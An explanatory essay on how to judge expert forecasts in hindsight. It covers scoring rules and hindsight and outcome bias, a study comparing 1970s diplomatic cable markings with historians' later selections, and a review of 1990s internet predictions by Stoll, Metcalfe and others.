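# How Expert Judgments of Unprecedented Events Held Up in Hindsight

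## How to judge an expert judgment in hindsight

When something happens that has no close precedent, people ask experts what it is, how large it will get, how it works and what to do about it before much evidence is available. Years may pass before anyone can check the answers. In mid-March 2020, for example, epidemiologists at Imperial College London estimated that about 0.9% of the people in Great Britain who caught COVID-19 would die of it. Later studies did not change that figure much. Twelve days after the estimate, the World Health Organization told the public that the disease was not airborne, but scientists now accept that it is.

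Both statements were contemporaneous judgments, recorded during the event and before its outcome was known. The estimate survived, meaning that most qualified people still accept it without substantial correction now that the evidence is in, but the statement about airborne spread did not. Finding out whether the surviving judgments shared any traits that a careful reader could have noticed at the time requires a fair way to sort survivors from failures. This is hard because whoever does the sorting already knows how things turned out.

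### Five kinds of judgment

An expert can be right about one thing and wrong about another in the same paragraph, so it helps to sort the statements by kind. The statements below are invented examples about an unfamiliar fungus found in a country's wheat.

| Kind | Example | When it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | "We will lose 5 to 10% of this year's crop." | The measured loss falls in the range or very near it. |
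| Mechanism | "The spores travel on farm machinery, not on the wind." | Later experiments and field studies support the same route. |
| Consequences | "Bread prices will bring down the government." | The government falls, and bread prices are a large part of the reason. |
| Importance | "People will date modern farming from this year." | Those who later write the history give the year that place. |
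| Advice | "Burn the infected fields now." | Qualified people who know how the fungus works would still say to burn them. |

Forecasts of numbers are the easiest to judge, provided the expert gave a number. A forecast of "serious losses" fits almost any harvest. Claims about mechanism often have several parts, and the agronomist may turn out to be right about the machinery but wrong about the wind. Predicted consequences are harder to judge because people who heed a warning can prevent what it predicted. Claims about importance may never be settled. Advice combines a claim about the world with a view of what is worth sacrificing, so two people can agree on every fact about the fungus and still disagree about the burning.

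### Probabilities and scores

Many expert statements include a probability, or should. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance of drought, neither a drought nor a wet summer can prove the forecast wrong. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff illustrated this difficulty with nuclear war in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). If someone claims that the chance of a nuclear war during the 1960s was 7%, or 98.6%, nobody can prove the claim wrong, because the absence of such a war rules out only a probability of 100%.

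A single outcome is some evidence of whose estimate was better, but it is far from proof. If one expert said 20% and another said 80%, and the event happens, the odds that the second had the better estimate go up fourfold. Repeated forecasts give stronger evidence. If an expert gives 20% to each of twenty unrelated events and none happens, the chance of that under the expert's own figures is about 1.2%, and a reader may fairly conclude that the figures were too high.

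With a long series of judgments, one can measure calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the claims prove true. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, 20% of the events they give a 20% chance will happen. The usual measure of overall accuracy is the Brier score, where lower is better. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not.

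Suppose the true chance is p and the forecaster states q. The score to expect on average is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster controls only the term (q − p)², which is zero when q equals p, so forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by misreporting what they believe. The remaining term reflects the uncertainty of the event itself. If the true chance is 20%, a forecaster who says 20% averages 0.16 (lower is better), one who says 50% averages 0.25, and one who says 0% averages 0.20. But on any single occasion, the forecaster who says 0% has an 80% chance of getting the best score of the three, so grading experts on one event will usually favor overconfidence.

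Calibration alone is also not enough to make forecasts useful. If 20 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who says 20% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which events to prepare for. That forecaster's average Brier score is 0.16, while one who gave 100% to the 20 events that happened and 0% to the rest would average zero, the best possible score.

These methods work poorly for unprecedented events. Such events happen one at a time, so there may be no comparable set from which to take a base rate (how often such a thing happens). Experts also tend to describe them with words like "likely" or "unthinkable" instead of the numbers needed for scoring, so somebody has to decide years later what the words meant.

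### Hindsight bias

A reader who knows the outcome is prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more foreseeable than it was. Fischhoff's 1975 experiments are the classic demonstration. He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and listed four ways it might have ended. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence giving one of the endings as the true one. Each of these groups got a different ending, so three of them got a false one. Everyone then estimated the probability of all four endings from the facts in the passage.

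Students who were given no ending to the story put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, compared with 57.2% among those who believed the British had won. Across six such comparisons, using four different stories, hearing an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 cases, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also changed how relevant particular facts seemed. Students with no ending rated the relevance of the line about British officers learning caution "only after sharp reverses" at 4.28 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.78 among those who thought the British had won.

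People who learn an outcome may be right to raise their estimate of how likely it was, because the outcome is evidence. Someone who draws a blue ball from an urn of unknown mixture should raise their estimate of the share of blue balls. Fischhoff therefore changed the question. He told 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it, and he asked 94 others to guess what students who did not know the ending had said. He could measure the error in both groups because he had the uninformed students' answers. Knowing the ending still raised estimates, by 9.2 points in the group of 80 and 8.7 in the group of 94.

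People also misremember their own predictions in hindsight. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, had Israeli students give probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Between two weeks and several months after the trip, they asked the same students, without warning, to recall their figures. About three-quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% when students recalled their predictions two weeks after making them, and 84% when they did so several months after. The tendency to remember giving lower probabilities to events they believed had not happened was weak, with 57% of students showing it.

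The original predictions were fairly well calibrated except at the lowest probabilities. The students reported that 10% of the events they had called impossible took place, as did 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. Such surprises were nearly absent from the predictions they remembered making. Fischhoff and Beyth warned that a person who gave an event a 30% chance but remembers giving it 50% will resolve to be ready for the next 50% event, and will be surprised again by the next 30% one.

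*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations, which is a similar size on a different scale. Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, though pooling all its comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. On balance, this work indicates that the bias is real, but its size varies a good deal with the task, so it would be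 wrong to assume that every retrospective verdict is off by ten points.

Hindsight bias also takes more than one form. For *Hindsight Bias and COVID-19* (2022), Giroux, Derksen and colleagues asked Canadians and Americans in the summer of 2020 to forecast cases and deaths in six countries. Eight to ten weeks later, they told participants the actual counts and asked them to recall their forecasts. Participants remembered their forecasts as closer to the counts than they had been. Yet the same people rated the pandemic as avoidable and as something they could not have foreseen. A person can therefore sincerely say that nobody saw an event coming while misremembering their own forecasts as more accurate than they were.

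In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff reports that telling people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might help. Dated documents, such as cables and survey responses, make this somewhat easier because they don't change as memories do. But they don't solve the problem of judging which parts mattered at the time. A reader who knows the outcome will find the one prescient sentence in a long memorandum, and may credit the writer with an emphasis that was never there.

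### Being wrong and being unreasonable

Outcome bias means rating a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker could have known. It differs from hindsight bias, which affects the estimate of how likely something was, and it can appear even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. Baron and Hershey (1988) designed the experiments in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* to show this.

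Baron and Hershey described a 55-year-old man with heart pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. Twenty students rated the quality of the thinking behind this and similar decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They gave the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Baron and Hershey questioned eight students afterwards. Seven said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but those seven had also rated decisions higher when the outcome was good.

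The students may have suspected that the physician knew something more, so Baron and Hershey ran a version with money and a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing more to know. In it, a man turns down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, a new group of students rated that choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated a man who took the sure $200 lower when they learned that the gamble would have paid off.

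Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation scenario with 692 people, each shown only one ending. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. The gap is much larger than in 1988, though the change of design makes the two hard to compare. Unlike the students in 1988, most of these participants thought the outcome *should* count, so some of what looks like bias may be a different idea of what makes a decision good. But the 44 participants who said it should not count also gave higher ratings after a success.

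Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence of how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey allow that a bad result is a reason to suspect a bad decision when the decision-maker knew things that the judge does not. This matters for officials who acted on secret reports, but much less for an expert who published both the reasoning and the data.

So judging an expert means asking both whether the forecast was right and whether it was reasonable given the evidence at the time. In the wheat example, an agronomist might sample every field within reach in the first week and forecast a 5% loss, but the country loses 30% because the fungus was already thick in a region that nobody had yet visited. That forecast was wrong but reasonable. A colleague who never left the office might say there is nothing to worry about and turn out to be right because a freak dry spell kills the spores. That success is no reason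 to trust the colleague next time. To tell such cases apart, one needs to know what evidence was available that week, how confident the expert claimed to be, and whether others with the same evidence objected.

Courts have also found it difficult to judge experts in hindsight. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced a group of scientists and a former government official to six years in prison for manslaughter, after an earthquake killed about 300 people in L'Aquila. *Looking Backward and Forward* (Bernstein et al., 2016) attributes the verdict to hindsight, arguing that the court expected the group to have known more than it could have. The prosecution said its case was about careless reassurance, not failure to predict the earthquake. An appeals court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and reduced the official's sentence.

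### Famous failures

Collections of failed predictions leave out the successful ones. The astronomer Clifford Stoll's 1995 column doubting the internet often appears in them. It was wrong on several counts, but it doesn't show how often informed people in 1995 were wrong. If a thousand experts make one forecast each and 900 are right, a collector can still fill a book with the other hundred, and its readers will think experts are usually wrong.

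Forecasters can look gifted through luck alone. If a thousand people each guess ten coin tosses, about one of them will get all ten right, and that person will look gifted to anyone who did not see the other 999. A reviewer can avoid this mistake by choosing which judgments to study before looking at how they turned out, for example by taking every cable from a given period or every answer to a survey. If only the famous examples remain, they can still show how a judgment went wrong, but a reviewer can't calculate an error rate from them.

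### What stands in for a later consensus

The later consensus is what most qualified people accept once the evidence is available. Nobody publishes it under that name, so anyone checking an old judgment has to use a substitute.

Measured outcomes are the most solid basis for judging an expert in hindsight, but only if they measure what the expert was judging. Official counts of COVID-19 cases leave out untested infections, so an expert who correctly forecast infections would seem to have forecast too many. For judgments about mechanism, the usual substitute is a scientific review. A good review weighs many studies against each other, but it reflects the evidence available when it was written, and a later review may support a judgment that an earlier one contradicted.

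Official inquiries can obtain documents and question witnesses, so they are valuable sources on what people knew and when. But governments rarely hold inquiries into things that went well, as Baron and Hershey point out, so inquiries over-represent bad outcomes. The people who run them also know the outcome before they start.

Historians' choices of what to write about are almost the only evidence of an event's importance. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued that the significance of an event depends on later events, which no witness could have known. On that view, some contemporaries who misjudged an event's importance could not have judged it correctly. Historians' choices are also slanted. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney's complaint that his colleagues make the existing order look inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed" and neglecting the ones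 that lost. An observer who took a losing movement seriously may have been right about its strength at the time.

Sometimes researchers reach no consensus, or only a partial one. For example, they can agree closely on how many people died in an epidemic but still dispute whether closing schools did more good than harm. In that case, expert advice on closing schools can't yet be judged right or wrong, and should be counted as an open question.

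## What diplomats thought important in the 1970s and what historians chose

Claims about importance take longer to check than most other expert judgments. Historians may need decades to settle on what mattered, and they seldom comment on the events they leave out. US State Department files offer a rare chance to check many such claims at once. During the 1970s, diplomats marked their messages for secrecy, urgency and the rank of the intended reader. Decades later, official historians chose a small share of those messages to print. Comparing the markings with the historians' choices gives a rough measure of how well people in the middle of events can tell which ones will matter.

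### Danto's ideal chronicler

Arthur Danto argued in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965) that people can't know at the time which events historians will find important. He imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows everything that happens the moment it happens and writes it down at once. When rebels in Prague threw the emperor's officials out of a window in 1618, the chronicler would have recorded who pushed whom, but could not have written that the Thirty Years War began that day, because nobody could know that the fighting would last thirty years. The chronicler also could not have described Isaac Newton's birth as the birth of a great scientist.

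Danto called such descriptions narrative sentences. They describe one event by referring to a later one, and historians use them constantly because much of an event's significance depends on what it led to. The chronicler knows everything that is happening but not what will happen later, so even a complete chronicle would leave that significance out. Closer observation would not help, because the later events have not happened yet.

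Philosophers still disagree about how much this proves. Virmajoki (2025), in *Defeating the Ideal Chronicler*, objects that the thought experiment confuses the properties of events with the relations between them. A recent paper, *What did Danto show?*, accepts that some explanations have to wait but argues that everyone already knew this, so little of practical importance follows. It adds that explanations may also have to wait because people can lack the concept they need. For example, some old astronomical photographs include a black hole, but the astronomers who first looked at them had no concept of one and could not have recognized it.

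Danto's conclusion is about knowledge, but people may still guess well at things they can't know. Many people called the moon landing historic as they watched it, and historians have agreed. Politicians and journalists, however, call so many events historic that they are bound to be right about some. In *Predicting history*, Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) set out to measure how good such guesses are. Das reports in *Historical significance is extremely difficult to predict* that Danto's thesis had "stunned" Duncan Watts, who led the work, because it seemed to undermine the idea that people can reason about the consequences of their actions.

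### Two million cables

In the 1970s, Washington and its embassies exchanged most of their important news by cable, a short text message sent over secure lines. Risi and colleagues used 1,952,029 cables from 1973, when the State Department began storing them electronically, to 1979. Most dealt with routine matters such as officials' travel plans. The researchers treated each cable as one event, a simplification, since a long negotiation could produce dozens of cables.

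To estimate how important a cable had seemed to its author, the researchers scored it on 22 markers that authors could attach. Two historians who knew the period read hundreds of cables to decide how much weight each marker deserved, and a cable's score was the sum of its markers' weights. A secret classification, an "eyes only" instruction or the label "Cherokee", which meant that a cable needed the attention of the president or the secretary of state, raised the score. Labels for administrative business lowered it.

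The researchers used *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official documentary record of American foreign policy, as their measure of later historians' judgment. State Department historians compile it decades after the events, and by law it must be thorough, accurate and reliable. These historians had printed 1,723 of the cables, about one in 1,130.

### Precision, recall and the results for 1979

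The collection holds 321,654 cables from 1979, of which historians later printed 168. To turn scores into yes-or-no predictions, the researchers used the cut-off that gave the best overall result. The score flagged 770 cables, of which historians had printed 17. It missed the other 151 printed cables.

Historians chose 17 of the 770 flagged cables, a precision of 2.2%. Those 17 were 10.1% of the 168 cables historians chose in all, a figure known as recall. A random sample of 770 cables would contain, on average, only 0.4 that historians chose. The markers did about 42 times better than that, so they did help predict what would later seem important.

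A stricter cut-off usually raises precision but lowers recall, so the researchers compared methods by a measure that combines the two, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both precision and recall are high. A person who flagged every cable from 1979 would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 0.05%. The ordinary average of those figures is about 50%, but the F1 score is only 0.001. The diplomats' markers have an F1 score of 0.036.

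The researchers also trained a machine learning model to stand in for the ideal chronicler. They gave it the cables from 1973 to 1978, marked to show which ones historians had printed, and tested it on those from 1979. The model could use thousands of features, including the subject matter of the text, which the researchers had sorted into 500 topics.

| Method | Cables flagged | Of these, printed | Printed cables missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
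|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomats' markers | 770 | 17 | 151 | 2.2% | 10.1% | 0.036 |
| Trained model | 200 | 27 | 141 | 13.5% | 16.1% | 0.147 |

The model's F1 score is four times as high, mainly because it raised far fewer false alarms. It also had an advantage no diplomat could have had in 1979, because it was trained on choices historians made decades later. Even so, it missed five-sixths of the printed cables. The two methods found mostly different printed cables, with only three on both lists. Together they found 41 and missed 127.

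Risi and colleagues estimate that a similar model, with a cut-off chosen to miss fewer of the printed cables, might find more than 80% of them but would raise many more false alarms. That could suit an archivist with time to read the extra cables, but it would not help a secretary of state who has only an hour.

### Why trivial events swamp a good signal

The markers look much better in a test with fewer trivial cables. The researchers built samples from all seven years, each containing every printed cable and a set number of unprinted ones. The last column below, derived from the F1 formula, gives the score for flagging every cable.

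| Unprinted cables for each printed one | F1 from diplomats' markers | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 1,132 (the full collection) | 0.05 | 0.002 |

In the 1979 counts, the score flagged 10.1% of the cables that historians would print and 0.23% of the rest, so a printed cable was about 43 times as likely to be flagged. But unprinted cables outnumbered printed ones by 1,914 to 1, so there were about 44 false alarms (1,914 ÷ 43) for each correct choice, a precision of 2.2%. With equal numbers of each kind, the same cut-off would have given a precision of about 98%, though the diplomats would have been no better at telling the two apart.

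Recall also falls, because the researchers chose the best cut-off for each sample. When trivial cables are very common, a lenient cut-off lets in thousands of them, so the best cut-off is strict and also excludes more of the important cables.

How good contemporaries seem at judging importance therefore depends heavily on how many trivial events the test includes. The markers' advantage over flagging everything grows from about 1.3 times in the smallest sample to almost 30 times in the full collection, even though their score falls sharply. A test that asks people to choose between one famous event and one forgotten one will make them look perceptive. Outside such a test, forgotten events far outnumber famous ones, so a commentator who is good at judging importance can still be wrong most times he or she calls something historic.

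### What the diplomats noticed and what they overlooked

The markers did well with the highest-scoring cables. Eight of the top ten concerned what the researchers regard as the most important events of the period, including the Iranian Revolution, the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia and the civil war in El Salvador. Senior officials were already following all of these events closely, so it took little foresight to mark the cables as important.

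The diplomats' markers were least reliable when they involved secrecy. Nearly all of the 25 highest-scoring cables that historians left out were secret, and many carried the "Cherokee" label or a "flash" marking for urgency. The top two reported sensitive contacts with foreign leaders. A leak could embarrass a leader or end the talks, so diplomats have good reason to restrict such cables whether or not anything comes of the contact.

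The trained model rejected both of those cables, largely because it took account of their subject matter. It also ranked a cable titled "Passing the Torch: Saddam Is Solidly In Charge" in the top 0.03%, although its author had sent it to many readers without marking it urgent.

The model failed on a brief message about a review of the State Department's policy against hiring gay people, giving it the second-lowest score of any cable that historians printed. Its author had labeled it administrative and left it unclassified, and historians printed no other cable like it from those years, so the model had little to learn from. Scholars now see the message as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights.

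Some signs of the change were visible at the time. The department had dismissed 600 people on morals charges by the end of 1950, according to ADST's *The Lavender Scare* (2015), a collection of diplomats' recollections. In 1973 a federal judge ruled that sexual orientation alone could not justify dismissal from a federal job. Two years later, the Civil Service Commission said it would consider gay and lesbian applicants case by case. An attentive personnel officer might have guessed that the policy review would matter, but the labels were designed to get a cable onto the right desk and had no place to record such a guess. Danto's argument explains why nobody could have been sure of the message's significance, but not why it looked so trivial.

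### How far to trust the comparison

Diplomats marked a cable "flash" when it was urgent and classified it secret when its contents needed protection. They were not asked to predict what future historians would care about, so some of the 753 false alarms were correct judgments of urgency or secrecy. Risi and colleagues call the score an imperfect proxy and suggest trying other scoring rules, or finding archives in which writers said more directly what they thought was important.

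Historians also print only a sample of the cables on any subject. If a dozen cables describe one negotiation and historians print only the best, flagging any of the other eleven counts as a false alarm. The researchers read all 200 cables the trained model had flagged and found that 83 of its 173 false alarms dealt with the same subjects as its correct choices. If all 83 count as correct, precision rises from 13.5% to 55%. With recall unchanged, F1 rises from 0.14 to 0.24 by the researchers' figures, which appear to be rounded down. They made this correction only for the trained model, but the diplomats' false alarms may well include similar near misses.

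The official record was also unfinished. At least eleven volumes covering some part of 1979 were unpublished when the journal accepted the study in April 2019. The Office of the Historian's *Status of the Foreign Relations of the United States Series* shows that the volume on the Iranian Revolution was still under declassification review at the end of 2020, more than a year after the study appeared. The first volume on the hostage crisis in Tehran came out in November 2020, and the office's *Press Release* (2024) announced the volume on national security policy. An urgent cable from Tehran could therefore count as a false alarm because officials had not yet cleared the relevant volume for release.

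The counts are consistent with such a gap. Historians had printed about one in 1,050 of the cables from 1973 to 1978 but one in 1,900 of those from 1979. New volumes can only add to the 17 correct choices, so the precision of 2.2% is a minimum for that cut-off. Recall could rise or fall, because the new volumes will also contain cables that the markers missed.

Even a complete record would reflect the judgment of particular people. Linda Qaimmaqami, who selected the documents for the Office of the Historian's volume on the hostage crisis, describes in its *Preface* looking for the "events, people, and decisions that truly moved the crisis from stage to stage". The volume concentrates on policymaking in Washington, and a historian of Iran or of the hostages' families would have chosen different documents.

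An earlier experiment suggests how much such choices can vary. In History Lab's *Machine Made History*, researchers at Columbia University ranked events from 1973 to 1977 by sudden increases in the number of cables about a subject. They then asked Daniel Sargent, a historian of American foreign policy in the 1970s, for his own top ten without showing him theirs. The two lists share about three entries: the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, the Panama Canal treaties and President Carter's human rights policy.

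Sargent deliberately used hindsight, and included the 1976 fall of the Gang of Four, the radical faction around Mao's widow, even though it "barely registered with Americans at the time". But the list leaves out the fall of South Vietnam, which ranked fourth by cable traffic and which other historians might well put near the top. Sargent acknowledged that others might disagree. The lists therefore differ because of a historian's priorities as well as the limits of what people could see in the 1970s.

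Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was "substantively correct" on balance. Their results show that picking a few hundred important cables out of a vast number is very hard, even for a model with many advantages. The results are weaker evidence for Danto's explanation, which is that the events that would make the cables significant had not happened yet. If two historians working separately would agree on only half of the cables to print, even someone with perfect foresight would do badly at predicting either one's choices. The researchers suggest testing how much scholars agree with one another, and whether they would agree more with the model.

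*Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) recommends another way to test historians' judgment. In tournaments, historians would predict the contents of newly released documents they have not seen, and organizers would score the answers. This would help identify historians who reason well about gaps in the evidence. It would not settle which documents matter, because two historians could predict a cable's contents equally well and still disagree about whether it belongs in the official record.

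## Commentary on the internet in the 1990s

People who wrote about the internet in the 1990s made open predictions, often under their own names, whereas the views of 1970s diplomats on what would matter later have to be inferred from how they marked their cables for urgency and secrecy. Researchers had used computer networks for decades, but the World Wide Web, a system of linked pages that Tim Berners-Lee began building in 1990, brought them to the public within about five years. Commentators had to guess how people would use the new medium before most of the public had tried it.

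### The predictions database

Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* holds more than 4,200 statements that about 1,000 people made between 1990 and 1995. Janna Anderson, an Elon professor, led the work in 2003 with the help of 65 undergraduates. According to the university, the team spent a month listing 200 "Internet personalities" of the period, then eight months searching for their names in books, newspapers and magazines. The students recorded any prediction they found, whoever had made it, and collected material from nearly 500 publications.

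This method favors people journalists already liked to quote. Bill Gates of Microsoft and Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, are overrepresented because each published a book full of predictions. Many quotations passed through a reporter and an editor before the team collected them. Elon University's *Understanding Search Fields in the Early ’90s Predictions Database* notes that the team also left out statements without a clear date. People who thought the internet too trivial to write about are probably missing too.

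The team did not score the predictions, because it thought most were too recent to judge. More than twenty years later, many are easier to assess. Ten of the less famous ones, on five subjects, can't give a success rate because they are too few and were chosen deliberately, but they show several ways a prediction can be partly right.

**Commerce.** Stratford Sherman wrote in *Fortune* in 1994 that online shopping would not transform retailing overnight and would probably start with music, software and personal computers. This held up well, although Sherman did not mention books, which Amazon began selling in 1995. Another 1994 essay, "The History of the Future", predicted that within a couple of years people would expect even the little restaurant on the corner to have an internet listing. People did come to expect this, but it took much longer.

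In January 1995 the journalist Vic Sussman called it "virtually inevitable" that Americans would demand stronger privacy protections, because computers were making personal data cheaper to collect. Many did demand them, and California passed a broad privacy law in 2018, but thirty years after the prediction Congress had not passed a general one. John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, predicted that by 1998 the internet would provide automatic and "fully private" communication worldwide. He was right that strong encryption would become automatic, but WhatsApp finished turning it on for its billion users only in 2016, and even then the company could see who was contacting whom.

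**Democracy.** Robert Anderson and colleagues at the research organization RAND observed in 1995 that democracies tended to be better connected, and judged that connectivity would probably help countries trying to become democratic. The writer Dinty Moore saw no old institutions "tumbling down any time soon" and thought a dissident with a modem should be "very, very careful". Moore's advice to dissidents has held up especially well, because governments have used the internet to censor and watch them. Dissidents have also used it to organize, and researchers still disagree about its overall effect on democracy.

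Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, predicted in 1991 that working from home would become more attractive once networks carried high-quality pictures and sound. George Gilder, a writer on technology, asked that year why anyone would commute once every home had a computer on a fiber network. In 1995 Paul Crisci predicted more modestly that managers and professionals in larger firms would commonly work at home part-time. About 6% of American workers mostly worked from home in 2019, when fast connections were already widespread, and about 18% did in 2021, after the pandemic had closed offices. Dertouzos was right about the technology, and Crisci came close to describing today's hybrid work. Gilder overlooked the other reasons people go to an office.

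In 1994, the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor described a best case, in which amateur writers and video makers would invent a new entertainment medium, and a worst case, in which networks would mainly foster addiction to "electronic narcotics". Amateurs did create such a medium, and many people now worry about compulsive use of it. Kapor was perceptive about both possibilities, but he gave no probabilities, so it is unclear which he thought more likely.

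### Clifford Stoll's column

Clifford Stoll had been online for two decades when *Newsweek* published his column "The Internet? Bah!" in February 1995. The column is now so notorious that people blame it for errors it does not contain. The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995*, for example, introduces a reprint by saying that Stoll expected the internet to die after 1996, a prediction the column does not make. Stoll argued that enthusiasts had oversold the internet.

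Stoll was most clearly wrong about publishing and shopping. He wrote that no online database would replace the daily newspaper, and he mocked Negroponte for predicting that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet. *Newsweek* itself stopped printing in 2012, though it later resumed. Stoll also pointed out that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month, and he added that the internet had no trustworthy way to send money and no salespeople.

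The missing payment system was an obstacle in early 1995, but companies had a strong motive to build one. Stoll's comparison with the mall showed that online shopping was small, but not how fast it might grow. He made a similar mistake about politics when he noted that fewer than 30 voters had logged in to read a local candidate's position papers. But he was right to doubt the enthusiasts' claim that stores would become obsolete, since online sales now make up only about a sixth of American retail.

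Stoll did better on unreliable information. He complained that the internet had no editors or reviewers, so readers could not tell what was worth reading. He described spending 15 minutes looking for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar and finding a biography written by a child, a broken computer game and a picture of a London monument. Better search engines and Wikipedia soon made such facts easy to find. His general complaint has lasted much better, because false and unchecked material is still a serious problem.

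Elon University's *More from Clifford Stoll* collects other remarks from 1995, and their accuracy is just as mixed. Stoll said extra bandwidth would not end congestion because people would use it to send larger files, which describes well what later happened with video. He also expected someone to work out how to charge for online information within ten years, and Apple was selling songs online by 2003. But he wrongly doubted that his telephone would merge with his computer.

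Stoll also thought that obscurity and the difficulty of finding things out would continue to protect people's privacy. He assumed that a current limit would last, although Sussman had noticed that same year that finding things out was getting easier. *Re-reading Clifford Stoll's 1995 Internet predictions* (WJC, 2018) makes a related criticism of the book Stoll published that spring, which barely covered the Web even as easy-to-use browsers were making it popular.

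Stoll later cheerfully admitted the mistake, writing "Wrong? Yep." He explained that he had been trying to counter the many claims that the internet would solve everyone's problems.

### Loneliness and a revised finding

Stoll also claimed in his column that computers and networks "isolate us from one another". He offered no data, but researchers at Carnegie Mellon University soon collected some. In 1995 and 1996 they gave Pittsburgh families computers and internet access, recorded how much each person used them, and surveyed the families before and after.

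*Internet Paradox* (Kraut, Patterson and colleagues, 1998) reported on 169 people in 73 households during their first one to two years online. People who used the internet more tended to talk less with their families, see their social circles shrink, and become lonelier and more depressed. The researchers called this a paradox because the participants used the internet heavily for communication, which is usually good for people. The study's news release made headlines, and Harvard's Belfer Center imagined worried parents considering whether to get rid of the technology.

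The team surveyed the families again in 1998. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) analyzed 208 people from 93 families and found that most of the harmful associations had disappeared. Greater internet use was associated with more depressive symptoms in the first period but fewer in the second. Loneliness was no longer linked to use, and only the link with stress remained.

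The researchers also followed a new group in 1998 and 1999, made up of 406 people who had recently bought a computer or a television (Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues, 2002, *Internet Paradox Revisited*). Those who used the internet more tended to report larger social circles and more time with friends and family face to face. Extraverts who used it more became less lonely, but introverts who did so became lonelier.

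None of this proves that the internet caused the changes. The researchers had tried to run an experiment by offering free internet service to a random half of the computer buyers. Within six months, however, 84% of the households without the offer had obtained access, compared with 94% of those with it. The difference was too small to study, so the team combined the two groups and compared heavier users with lighter ones. The team also relied on people's own reports of their internet use, which matched the automatic records only moderately well.

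In *New Study Finds Internet Use To Be Less Depressing, But Stressful* (2001), Robert Kraut told Carnegie Mellon News that the internet had become a better place to spend time since 1995. When the first families went online, few of their friends and relatives had access, so time on the internet may have taken them away from the people they knew. But the families had also gained experience by 1998, and following the same people could not separate the effect of that experience from the effect of changes in the internet. The 1998 paper may have described the early internet correctly and then gone out of date, or it may have reported a pattern that would not have appeared in another sample.

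Later studies have found mixed results. *Internet Use and Loneliness* (Hees, Tesch-Römer and Huxhold, 2019) followed Germans aged 40 to 85 for three years and found that general internet use predicted more loneliness, but contacting friends and family online seemed to protect against it, at least for people under 65. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness*, a 2025 study of 1,923 older Dutch adults, found that people who used the internet socially more often were later slightly less lonely. Stoll's sweeping claim has not held up, but he may have been right about some people and some uses.

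### Robert Metcalfe's collapse

Robert Metcalfe's prediction was much easier to test than Stoll's. Metcalfe, who invented the Ethernet system for connecting computers, wrote in *InfoWorld* in December 1995 that the internet would "catastrophically collapse" in 1996. It did not. *25 years on, here are the worst ever predictions about the internet* (Tait, 2016) recounts that Metcalfe blended a copy of the column with water at a 1997 conference and ate the result with a spoon.

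Metcalfe had given detailed reasons, some of which Elon University preserves. Traffic already overwhelmed parts of the network at busy times, such as when the verdict in O.J. Simpson's murder trial was announced. Because customers paid a flat rate, he thought providers would not earn enough to add capacity. He expected local telephone monopolies to lose interest in cheaper high-speed connections, and rival technical standards to fragment the Web. He also predicted that companies would retreat to private networks, making the public one less valuable to everyone else.

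Several of these problems did occur, including outages, slow connections, and fights over standards between browser makers. But Metcalfe's prediction depended on the problems getting worse faster than anyone could respond. Instead, investors put enormous sums into new capacity, partly because demand was growing so quickly, and flat-rate pricing became normal. Metcalfe understood the network's weaknesses better than most people, but that knowledge was not enough to predict how companies would react to them.

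### Paul Krugman and the fax machine

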